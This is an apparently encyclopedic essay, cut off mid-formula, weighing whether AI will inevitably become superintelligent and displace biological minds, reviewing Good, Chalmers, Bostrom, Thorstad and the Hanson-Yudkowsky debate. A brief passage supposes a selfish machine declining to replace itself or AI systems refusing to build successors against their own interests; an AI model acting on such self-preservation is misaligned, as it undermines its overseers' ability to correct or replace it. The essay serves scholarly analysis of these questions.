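# Will artificial intelligence inevitably become superintelligence, and could it supersede biological minds?

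## What is being claimed, and what does "inevitable" mean here?

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one yet. Some scientists, engineers and essayists claim that AI is bound to become superintelligent, and many of them add that biological minds will then give way to machines. Either claim could be true without the other. People might build a superintelligence and stay in charge of it, or machines of ordinary ability might push people out of most work by being cheap.

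Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of machines by reward), summarised the whole claim in four steps for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He argued that no government or organisation runs the world from a single point of view, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. He concluded that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". The "or" matters because an augmented human is still partly biological. TechTalks' *Life, death, and the inevitable rise of AI*, an August 2026 essay by a medical doctor, starts instead from the fact that bodies wear out and concludes that AI is "our successor and collaborator".

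### What an AI model is

Today's leading AI systems run on models, which are neural networks made of layers of simple processing units loosely inspired by nerve cells. The connections between units vary in strength, and each strength is a number called a weight. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets these weights during training. It gives the network an example, measures the error in the output, and slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. This procedure is called gradient descent. After enough repetitions, the network can handle examples that were not in its training data.

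The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers do this in practice. In pre-training, a model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the result, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. They may then connect the model to tools such as a web browser and a memory. This makes it an agent, a system that can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. All of this uses compute, the computing power developers need to train, run or experiment with AI systems. A leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

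Developers can make a model more capable by using more compute, either to train it or to let it work through each problem before it answers. They can also find methods that give the same ability with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. Ability does not rise evenly, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it "jagged" because a system can excel at a hard task and fail at a simpler one.

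### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Human-level AI can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as a capable person. Building AI is intellectual work, so human-level AI could help do it. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. If this process accelerates until machines far exceed human ability, it is called an intelligence explosion.

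Some uses of AI to make AI would not directly drive an intelligence explosion. In distillation, for example, developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This spreads ability cheaply, but it requires a stronger model to exist already, so it cannot directly advance the most capable AI. Superintelligence also may not require an explosion, since human researchers might reach it through steady work over a long time. Doubting the explosion is therefore not enough to refute the claim that AI will inevitably become superintelligence.

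In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set the threshold for superintelligence at a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This is a much higher bar than beating every expert at an exam. It also assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that can be measured and compared across very different systems. Chalmers adopted that assumption as a simplification, and the uneven abilities of current models cast some doubt on it. He also proposed to judge intelligence purely by behaviour, so the claim that AI will inevitably become superintelligent can be true whether or not any machine is conscious. Consciousness matters more to the claim that AI could supersede biological minds, because one may want to know whether whatever replaces them is itself a mind.

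The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, distinguished three forms that a superintelligence could take.

A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a software emulation of a brain that runs ten thousand times faster than the original. It reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. These figures are about right. At that speed, ten hours of reading take 3.6 seconds, and a four-hour afternoon allows 40,000 hours of thought, or four and a half years without sleep.

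A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of anything that exists now, across many fields. Companies and academic disciplines are much weaker versions of this. A stronger version would be a research institute staffed by a million copies of one capable model. How much adding more intellects helps depends on the task. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, points out that ten people looking for one fact online will find it only a bit sooner than one person.

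A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter, as humans are compared with other animals. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished this from mere speed by imagining a dog's mind running very fast. He doubted that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight.

Bostrom thought each form could eventually build the other two. He may be right, but the evidence for each form differs. If a thousand fast copies of a model finished a large project overnight, that would be some evidence about speed and collective work, but little about whether machines can have thoughts that no human could follow.

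### A short history of the idea

The idea is older than the electronic computer. In June 1863 the writer Samuel Butler told readers of a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, predicted that machines would acquire a self-regulating power that would be to them what intellect is to people. It also called for the destruction of every machine, in a tone that is hard to take entirely seriously. Butler later developed the letter into the novel *Erewhon*. Alan Turing (1951) cited the novel in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme, when he predicted that machines would at some stage take control. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism, which was that a machine better than people at everything intellectual would also be better at designing machines.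 He named the result an intelligence explosion. Good called this machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to explain to people how they can control it. Chalmers quotes the sentence without this proviso, while Vinge includes it.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the second half of the claim explicit in *Mind Children* (1988). A passage that opens The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* foresees a "postbiological" world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Vinge's 1993 paper popularised the word "Singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge thought the old ways of predicting the future would fail after that point. Bostrom's 2014 book is more guarded. KIT's *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* reconstructs its central argument, in which an intelligence explosion is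 "a serious possibility" and human extinction is a plausible default outcome if it happens, which Bostrom saw as a reason to prepare.

The predicted dates have a poor record. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. In his 1988 book, Moravec put humanlike performance on a ten-thousand-dollar computer forty years away. Ten years later, as he recalled in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), his new book put it on a thousand-dollar computer, again forty years away. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. A missed date is stronger evidence against a forecaster's timing than against the mechanism, which could work more slowly than predicted.

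### Three meanings of "inevitable"

In the strictest sense, something is inevitable if the laws of nature require it to happen. The TechTalks essay gives the example of hot tea cooling in a cold room, and calls AI the "inevitable outcome" of a universe in which complex, self-replicating structures can arise. But no known law requires anybody to build a computer. A nuclear war that destroyed every chip factory would violate no physics and might well prevent superintelligence for good, so the claim is false in this sense. The essay's better evidence is that several cultures developed writing and mathematics independently, but this suggests only that societies tend to find such things, which is a weaker claim than that a law requires them to.

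In another sense, "inevitable" means that superintelligence is the default outcome if development continues. Bostrom stated the general principle in an earlier paper, *The Future of Humanity* (2009), as the Technological Completion Conjecture. Under this conjecture, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. The conjecture could be false, because some possible technology might be too hard to develop with any amount of effort, or people might never develop it even if they keep doing science. Bostrom added that obtaining a capability does not mean using it. Chalmers put a similar condition on the prediction of superintelligence, which holds only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that keeps intelligent beings from exercising their capacity to create further intelligent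 systems, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention.

The last of these leads to the third meaning, that people could not prevent superintelligence even if they tried. Vinge took this position, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Sutton's first step, that no single authority controls the world, also fits this meaning. Yet even Vinge wrote that people remain free to set the initial conditions.

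Writers often shift between these meanings. If physics required superintelligence, the other two would follow, but the available evidence shows only that superintelligence is physically possible. That tells us very little about whether it will happen, since a railway tunnel under the Atlantic is also physically possible and nobody is building one.

Evidence about where AI is heading by default does not show that people are powerless to change its course. A house fire spreads by default, but a fire brigade can put it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. This is good evidence of where AI is heading if nobody interferes, but judging whether anybody could interfere requires evidence about governments, rivals and supply chains.

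The inference also fails in the other direction. If a ban on AI research proved impossible to enforce, the research would continue, but it might still fail. Similarly, no police force could stop people from tinkering with perpetual-motion machines, yet no such machine will ever run. This is why Vinge's sentence includes an "if".

### What "supersede" and "evolve" can mean

Machines might supersede people by *outperforming* them, *displacing* them from work and power, or *replacing* them altogether. Chess is an example of outperforming. Vinge wrote in 1993 that programs already played better than almost all humans, and people still play chess.

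Butler's letter describes both displacement and replacement. Butler expected people to become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", well fed but no longer in charge, which is displacement. Butler's example of replacement was that watches might one day entirely supersede clocks, which would then go extinct like the early reptiles. This has not happened. Sutton's fourth step, that the most intelligent things gain resources and power, is an argument for displacement, but it needs a further premise to support replacement.

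Moravec's position is harder to classify. In a 1995 interview archived by Elon University, he described robots as "a continuation of us", whose rise would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents. But parents do die, so the comparison still implies that machines would replace living people. Moravec disputes only whether this should count as a loss.

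"Evolve" also has two meanings. In everyday speech, a product evolves when its designers improve it. In biology, a population evolves by natural selection. Individuals vary, offspring inherit the differences, and the variants that leave more offspring become more common, whether or not anyone wants them to. In gradient descent, developers choose a target and an algorithm adjusts one network towards it. The TechTalks essay counts this as a way in which AI systems evolve, but nothing reproduces, so it is automated design. Butler was more careful. He proposed that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals, which is closer to breeding livestock than to evolution in the wild.

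Unlike the essay, Sutton sees AI as a break with evolution, a transition from beings that replicate to beings that are designed. In Sutton's account, we understand how a designed intelligence works, whereas we can have children without understanding how their intelligence works. Current models fit this account badly, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that their inner workings remain poorly understood. The distinction between design and selection is still useful, because designers pursue goals while selection favours whatever spreads. Fast improvement by designers is therefore not, by itself, evidence that AI systems will compete with living things for survival.

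### The questions that the full claim must survive

The full claim is a chain, and "inevitable" applies to all of it, so every link has to be close to certain. Five links that are each 90 per cent likely, given the ones before, leave a probability of about 59 per cent for the whole. A defender of the claim has to be able to answer yes to each of these questions:

1. Can a machine far exceed the best human minds at all, or is there a ceiling somewhere near our own level?
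2. Would continued development actually get there? An intelligence explosion would make the journey short, so it matters what that argument assumes, when self-improvement speeds up or dies out, and what measurements of AI progress show. Slower progress might also be enough.
3. Will people fail to stop it, either because they cannot or because they choose not to?
4. Would machines then keep a lasting advantage over living minds? This depends on how brains and computers compare as physical systems, on whether ageing and death put biological minds at a real disadvantage, and on how far people could improve themselves.
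5. Would that advantage lead from outperforming people to displacing them, and from there to replacing them, whether through competition that works like natural selection or through decisions that people and machines make?

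## What does the argument for an intelligence explosion assume?

The best-known reason to expect AI to far surpass human ability is an argument that I. J. Good published in 1965. The argument is only a few lines long, and most of the later debate is about what it leaves out.

### Good's inference

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

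The first part of this is nearly a matter of logic. Suppose people build such a machine, A. Because A is a better designer than any person, it can design a machine, B, that is better than the best machine people could have designed, and so better than A itself, provided that something better is possible. But Good's definition does not establish how much better B is than A, how long B takes to build, or whether B can design a better machine in turn. An explosion depends on how each machine compares with the one before it, and the definition only compares machines with people, so it does not justify the word "unquestionably".

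A parody makes the gap easier to see. In a 2012 reply to commentaries on his paper, Chalmers credits it to a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. A superteacher is someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects one, although the reasoning has the same form as Good's. If Good's conclusion is more plausible, some fact about machines must make it so. One possibility is that a teacher has to work with the brains pupils already have, while an AI designer can change the system that does the learning.

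Good guessed that if a machine as intelligent as a person could be built, one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. He was replying to B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building such a machine, since people can already make human brains by having children. Good gave no argument for the factor of two. If the true factor were a million, Bowden's objection would look much stronger.

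In another respect, Good assumed more than he needed. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) pointed out that a machine could start the process by being very good at building AI, even if it were still poor at charming people. His rough upper bound for the ability required was a machine with the talent of the mathematician John von Neumann, thinking faster than any human and along many lines at once. If that machine could not improve on its own design, human researchers could not either. He guessed that the process would start well below this level.

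### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers rewrote the argument in 2010 so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. It has three premises:

1. Within centuries, there will be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Within decades of AI, there will be AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Within decades of AI+, there will be AI++, which is Chalmers's label for superintelligence.

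Every premise carries the condition "absent defeaters", and so does the conclusion that there will be AI++.

To support the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine that engineers could eventually emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it too. He later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. Intelligence might evolve only by extraordinary luck, and we would still find ourselves on a planet where it had evolved.

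The second premise depends on what Chalmers called an *extendible method*, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, because getting better at conceiving children does not make them more intelligent. Brain emulation has the same problem, since improving an emulation's accuracy only brings it closer to the original brain. Machine learning, however, can be extended by improving the learning algorithm or training for longer. Today's leading models come from machine learning, so the premise looks more plausible now than it did in 2010.

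The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended forever. Chalmers answered that one modest extension is enough to get from AI to AI+, and that more intelligent systems would then find new methods.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which relies on what Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a system 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can design a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and the successor can do the same. Chalmers noted that the thesis need not hold for every possible system or for ever. It might be enough for it to hold for one type of AI over a hundred generations.

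McDermott also pointed out that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because each system in it must beat its predecessor by at least a fixed amount. This is right, but no definition can guarantee that anybody will be able to build the next system. Chalmers called proportionality the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on it. He also admitted that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible.

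The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers acknowledged that if it works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaling of it, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore offered a version that does not treat intelligence as a single quantity. This version assumes that some ability, such as programming, amplifies itself and that the abilities we care about rise with it. An explosion in programming might bring an explosion in science but do much less for wisdom or making peace.

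### The same first step can lead to very different places

If each generation of AI is 10 per cent more capable than the last, after fifty generations AI will be about 117 times as capable as at the start (1.1^50).

Chalmers gives an example of diminishing returns in which the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on. Intelligence then reaches 1.18 times its starting level after three generations and 1.206 times after five, but it never exceeds about 1.21 times.

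In both cases, every machine designs a better machine. Someone who saw only the first generation could not tell which case applied. The conclusion therefore depends on how the gains scale, which Good's inference leaves open.

Halving is a severe assumption, but milder ones can also stop an explosion. If the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is nine-tenths of the one before, the total levels off at about 2.65 times the starting level. If each gain is instead 10 per cent divided by the generation number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the total has no upper limit, but a hundredfold improvement takes about 60 billion billion generations.

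The arithmetic also leaves out how long each generation takes. Fifty generations would take just under a year at one week each, but a century at two years each. Chalmers got a fast result by separately assuming that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* puts the question of scaling into a formula. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets it out as follows:

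*Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. The formula is nearly true by definition, so the argument depends on how the two quantities change as AI improves.

Suppose a system twice as intelligent supplies twice the design effort. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly. Bostrom also considered the case in which recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. Thorstad reports that in this model intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and would become infinite at 18. No real machine could follow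 the equation that far, but one could follow it long enough for the growth to matter.

### Thorstad's doubts, and the best replies

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI might come close to human intelligence. He doubts that its growth would then accelerate long enough to make it orders of magnitude more intelligent. Chalmers's reply and Yudkowsky's report both predate Thorstad's paper but contain answers to most of its arguments.

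Thorstad argues that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an intelligence explosion, because a long period of accelerating growth is an extraordinary thing to predict and growth that looks explosive often flattens out. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Yudkowsky's answer to this style of argument is that there is no standard growth curve to extrapolate. Some processes have needed exponentially more effort for each step and others have not, so the prediction depends on which precedent is chosen. This objection is equally fair against anyone who is sure of a slowdown and anyone who is sure of an explosion, so those who predict an explosion still bear the burden of proof.

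Thorstad's best evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, known as Moore's law, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so more intelligent researchers would face it too.

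Yudkowsky replied that the human brains doing all this research stayed much the same. If chip designers ran on the chips they designed, each success would make the next round of research faster. The problem would have to get harder at just the right rate to cancel this out, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why that should begin just when AI takes over the work. Both sides accept that ideas can get harder to find, but they disagree about whether better researchers can more than make up for it. That depends on the returns to research, meaning how much AI improves when the effort spent on improving it grows by a given factor.

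Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and several other fields, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

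Chess gives Yudkowsky a partial answer, because programs also improve through better algorithms. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above IBM's Deep Blue while using about a fifth of the computing power. Whether progress counts as linear also depends on the scale. Equal gaps in chess ratings mean equal odds of winning, so when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. This is an example of Chalmers's problem of scale. For an intelligence explosion, the relevant measure is how much better a system becomes at AI research, which chess ratings don't measure.

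Bottlenecks could also slow an intelligence explosion. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the last tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Heat and the size of atoms also limit how much chips can improve.

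Yudkowsky replies with a comparison to the first nuclear reactor, which its builders controlled with a rod that absorbed neutrons. Unlike the uranium, an intelligent system could look for ways around whatever was slowing it down. It could begin with improvements that need no new factories, such as rewriting software or renting more computers. This argument is persuasive about any particular bottleneck but less so about all of them together, because removing one often exposes the next. Chalmers accepts that physical limits exist but sees little reason to think that human intelligence is near them.

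#### Where Chalmers and Bostrom are most exposed

Thorstad argues that Chalmers offered very little evidence for proportionality. Chalmers suggested that a 10 per cent increase in intelligence might well lead to a further increase of more than 10 per cent, and gave Alan Turing as an example. He wrote that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is one data point from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that the example conflates intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer. Finally, he doubts that Turing's machines could design anything.

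These objections seem right, and Chalmers's 2012 reply contains no better evidence for proportionality. His fallback in that reply is that the speed and number of AI systems could keep rising even if their algorithms stop improving near the human level. He imagined a system that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. That would be both a speed and a collective superintelligence. It would need a great deal of hardware, but it would not need each generation to think better than the last.

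Yudkowsky also draws on human evolution, which provides a longer run of data than the Turing example. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take evolution ten times as long as the step from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This is some evidence that intelligence does not become drastically harder to improve as it approaches our level. But Yudkowsky admits that the comparison is heavily simplified, and that the difficulty of improving intelligence almost certainly changes differently for human engineers than it did for evolution.

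Thorstad argues that most of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance (that AI will be easy to make more intelligent) are either modest or speculative. For example, developers could train an AI on the entire Library of Congress, but humanity already has that library and is not superintelligent. A single software insight might produce superintelligence, but Bostrom gives no evidence that such an insight exists.

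Bostrom gives a more specific argument from history. He supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, a rate broadly in line with Moore's law and software advances. This would mean that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, falls as capacity rises. Thorstad answers that effort actually rose 18-fold, and concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware increased.

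That conclusion holds only if we count progress in doublings, but Bostrom's formula counts it in absolute units. With a doubling every two years, a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, for 18 times the effort, so the effort per added transistor fell enormously. Thorstad's stronger point is that transistor counts don't measure intelligence. If intelligence rises by the same amount with each doubling of hardware, then each unit of intelligence took 18 times as much effort by 2014, and the history Bostrom cites supports the opposite of his conclusion.

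### One system or a whole economy?

Gains could compound inside a single AI system that pulls far ahead, or they could spread among thousands of systems that advance together. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 in blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a sudden takeoff.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results secret and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought this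 happened because useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never changed the brains of the people using them. He compared ordinary progress to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at constant speed. If the wheelbarrow's speed instead depended on how far it had already travelled, the same push would produce exponential growth. An AI that rewrites its own code would be in that position, and no human team ever has been. Hanson was unimpressed because this argument relied on a new and untested theory of what drives innovation, while his own used ideas that social scientists had long tested.

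Much of the disagreement is about how quickly improvements spread to competitors. Hanson observed that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry let many competitors survive. He attributed the difference mainly to information having become easier to copy. Yudkowsky agreed that copying matters. Human ancestors pulled ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements could not spread to the other species, while China can grow faster than Australia because it imports existing knowledge. He expected AI projects to be more like the apes, with incompatible designs and closely guarded secrets, but wrote that the rapid progress of open-source chess programs had moved him towards Hanson's view. Distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a rival's model, is another way for improvements to spread as Hanson described.

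If leaks are fast, a project that is a week ahead stays about a week ahead, but even a week could be decisive if self-improvement is fast enough. Hanson also expected rapid change. He thought an economy of machine workers might double in size every month to every year, compared with about every fifteen years when Yudkowsky wrote. The claim that superintelligence will arrive does not depend on which of them was right, because a whole economy of AI systems could reach it without any one system getting far ahead. Their disagreement matters more for whether people would have time to respond.

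### Why the conclusion is conditional

The assumptions behind the argument are of different kinds, and different things could refute them.

Some of the assumptions are conceptual. Intelligence, or at least some important ability, has to come in amounts that we can compare across very different systems, and designing AI has to draw on that ability. Successive improvements also have to be large enough on the chosen scale to add up to something worth calling superintelligence. Chalmers showed that careful definitions can deal with much of this, but using them moves the difficulty elsewhere in the argument.

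The argument's empirical assumptions are that AI will come from a method that can be improved to produce more intelligent AI, that better AI will be proportionately better at AI research, that its other abilities will improve along with its research ability, and that each generation will take little time to develop. Definitions cannot establish any of these. The second assumption, known as the proportionality thesis, is the weakest because there is little evidence for it and the conclusion is very sensitive to it.

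The political assumption is that somebody will keep building, which Chalmers covered with the phrase "absent defeaters". He distinguished situational defeaters, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources, from motivational ones, in which people or machines decide not to go on. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely to prevent an explosion. Good (1962) had already noticed that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Chalmers added that AI+ systems might refuse to create successors because of how people designed them, or because they were intelligent enough to see that doing so was against their interests.

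The argument can still fail despite this clause, because Chalmers did not count everything that would prevent superintelligence as a defeater. If every generation tried its best and the gains stopped anyway, the argument would have failed. But Chalmers conceded that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as proof that the capacity was never there. A defender could therefore blame a stalled explosion on a shortage of chips without giving up the argument.

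So even if every premise is true, they imply only that superintelligence will arrive unless something stops people or machines from building it. To conclude that it will arrive, we must also assume that nothing will stop them. That assumption concerns wars, governments and motives, and no theory of self-improvement can establish it.

### Superintelligence without an explosion

Superintelligence could arrive even if the argument for an intelligence explosion fails. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty. He gives these figures to show that exponential growth is often too slow to count as an explosion. But someone who claims only that AI will eventually become superintelligent could accept either rate, since both lead to a thousandfold increase.

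Hanson called Chalmers's conclusion too weak to be significant. He argued that average IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and culture develops as well, so intelligence would eventually reach extraordinary levels without an explosion. Chalmers answered that three points a decade comes to only 90 points in 300 years, which might give AI+ levels of intelligence but would fall far short of the gap between a human and a mouse.

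A slow route led by human researchers needs fewer assumptions, since no system has to design its successor and nobody has to show that generations become shorter. It still assumes that the gains don't shrink too quickly. If each gain is half the previous one, the total levels off at about 1.21 times the starting level, however many centuries people wait, unless they find a new method that starts a new series of gains.

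## Is there a ceiling on machine intelligence?

A ceiling on machine intelligence could be below the human level, or it could be at or just above it. Chalmers gave two arguments against a ceiling below the human level, and both start from the fact that human brains exist.

### Why machines should be able to match people

According to the argument from emulation, engineers could eventually simulate the brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the result would be AI. If we judge intelligence by behaviour, such a simulation would be intelligent almost by definition. A doubter therefore has to deny either that the brain is a machine, meaning a system whose parts interact according to laws, or that anybody could emulate it.

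Someone who believes a non-physical mind steers the brain could deny that the brain is a machine. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this one. Others think the brain is too complex for anybody to emulate. Chalmers answers them with a deliberately slow timetable. It allows the rest of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another century for any remaining internal structure, and a third for a body and its surroundings. He admits these are guesses, but the difficulty of emulating a brain today is weak evidence that nobody could do it in three hundred years.

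According to the argument from evolution, people should be able to produce what a blind process produced. The possibility that intelligence evolved only by extraordinary luck weakens this argument. Octopuses are some evidence against that possibility, because their intelligence evolved separately from ours and we would exist whether or not octopuses had become intelligent. Chalmers credits this point to Carl Shulman and Bostrom. It supports the view that evolution can readily produce some intelligence, although human-level intelligence has appeared only once on Earth.

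If either argument works, no general law about matter keeps machine intelligence below the human level. Any such ceiling would have to come from something that limits machines, or the people who build them, but did not limit brains or evolution.

### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with mechanical rules and enough arithmetic has a true sentence that it cannot prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates minds from machines. Any machine that proves theorems is equivalent to such a system, so there is a true sentence it cannot prove. He claimed that a mathematician reasoning from outside the system can always see that this sentence is true. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) and concluded that the brain relies on physical processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

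Gödel's theorem is beyond doubt, but it only shows that G is true *if F is consistent*. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that F can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. That may be a reasonable claim about a simple textbook system, but nobody could know it about a program as complicated as a brain.

Lucas's argument also assumes that the mathematician never contradicts himself, but real people do, and so do AI systems that guess. A system that sometimes contradicts itself is not a consistent formal system, so Gödel's theorem does not stop it from asserting G. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) offers a theorem about the limits of cognition that does not assume an infallible agent. But a limit on fallible agents would presumably apply to people too, so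 it would not show that machines are less capable than us.

Chalmers replied that even if Penrose is right, engineers could build artificial systems that use the same non-algorithmic processes as the brain, since Penrose thinks the brain is a physical system. The claim that AI will become superintelligent doesn't require it to run on an ordinary computer.

The AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord made the related argument that a machine limited to what ordinary computers can compute could never create one that goes beyond this limit. Chalmers answered that a mouse and Einstein might both fall within the limit, which would leave plenty of room for machines smarter than Einstein. He added that an AI that can manipulate physical processes might assemble a device that exceeds the limit, since the theory of computation only restricts what the AI can do with digital inputs and outputs.

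### Minds as complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argued for a different limit, that human-level AI is impossible. Human intelligence, in their view, is an ability of a complex system that includes the brain and the body. Such systems constantly exchange energy with their surroundings, their behaviour depends on context, and their past is a poor sample of their future. Computers can only run mathematical models, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that nobody can write one that models such a system well enough.

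This is a philosophical argument that draws on physics, rather than a proof. It assumes that building a machine with human abilities requires an adequate model of the human mind. But predicting a system is different from building another of the same kind. A simulation of the atmosphere soon diverges from the real weather but keeps producing plausible storms and fronts. Similarly, a brain emulation might diverge from the original within seconds and still behave like a sensible person.

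Landgrebe and Smith's stronger point is that conversation constantly produces new situations, which training data cannot cover. They inferred that machines would not master open-ended human conversation. Current language models hold such conversations well enough that this prediction now looks wrong, at least for conversations of ordinary length.

There may still be limits on how well anyone can understand a brain. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping* (Ozkirli, 2025) argues that complexity barriers may prevent neuroscientists from finding reliable mappings between brain measurements and behaviour. Such barriers would hinder a project that had to explain the brain before copying its abilities. But training a model by gradient descent doesn't require that explanation, and developers already train useful models whose inner workings they poorly understand.

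### A proof that learning to be human-like is intractable

The most precise argument for a low ceiling comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that the mind is a kind of computation and that human-like AI is therefore possible in principle, but they argue that no one could find it by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

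They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave. Each item pairs a situation *s* with a human behaviour *b*. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, to look for an algorithm *A* that fits in the available memory. *A* has to satisfy

*Pr[A(s) is human-like] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)*

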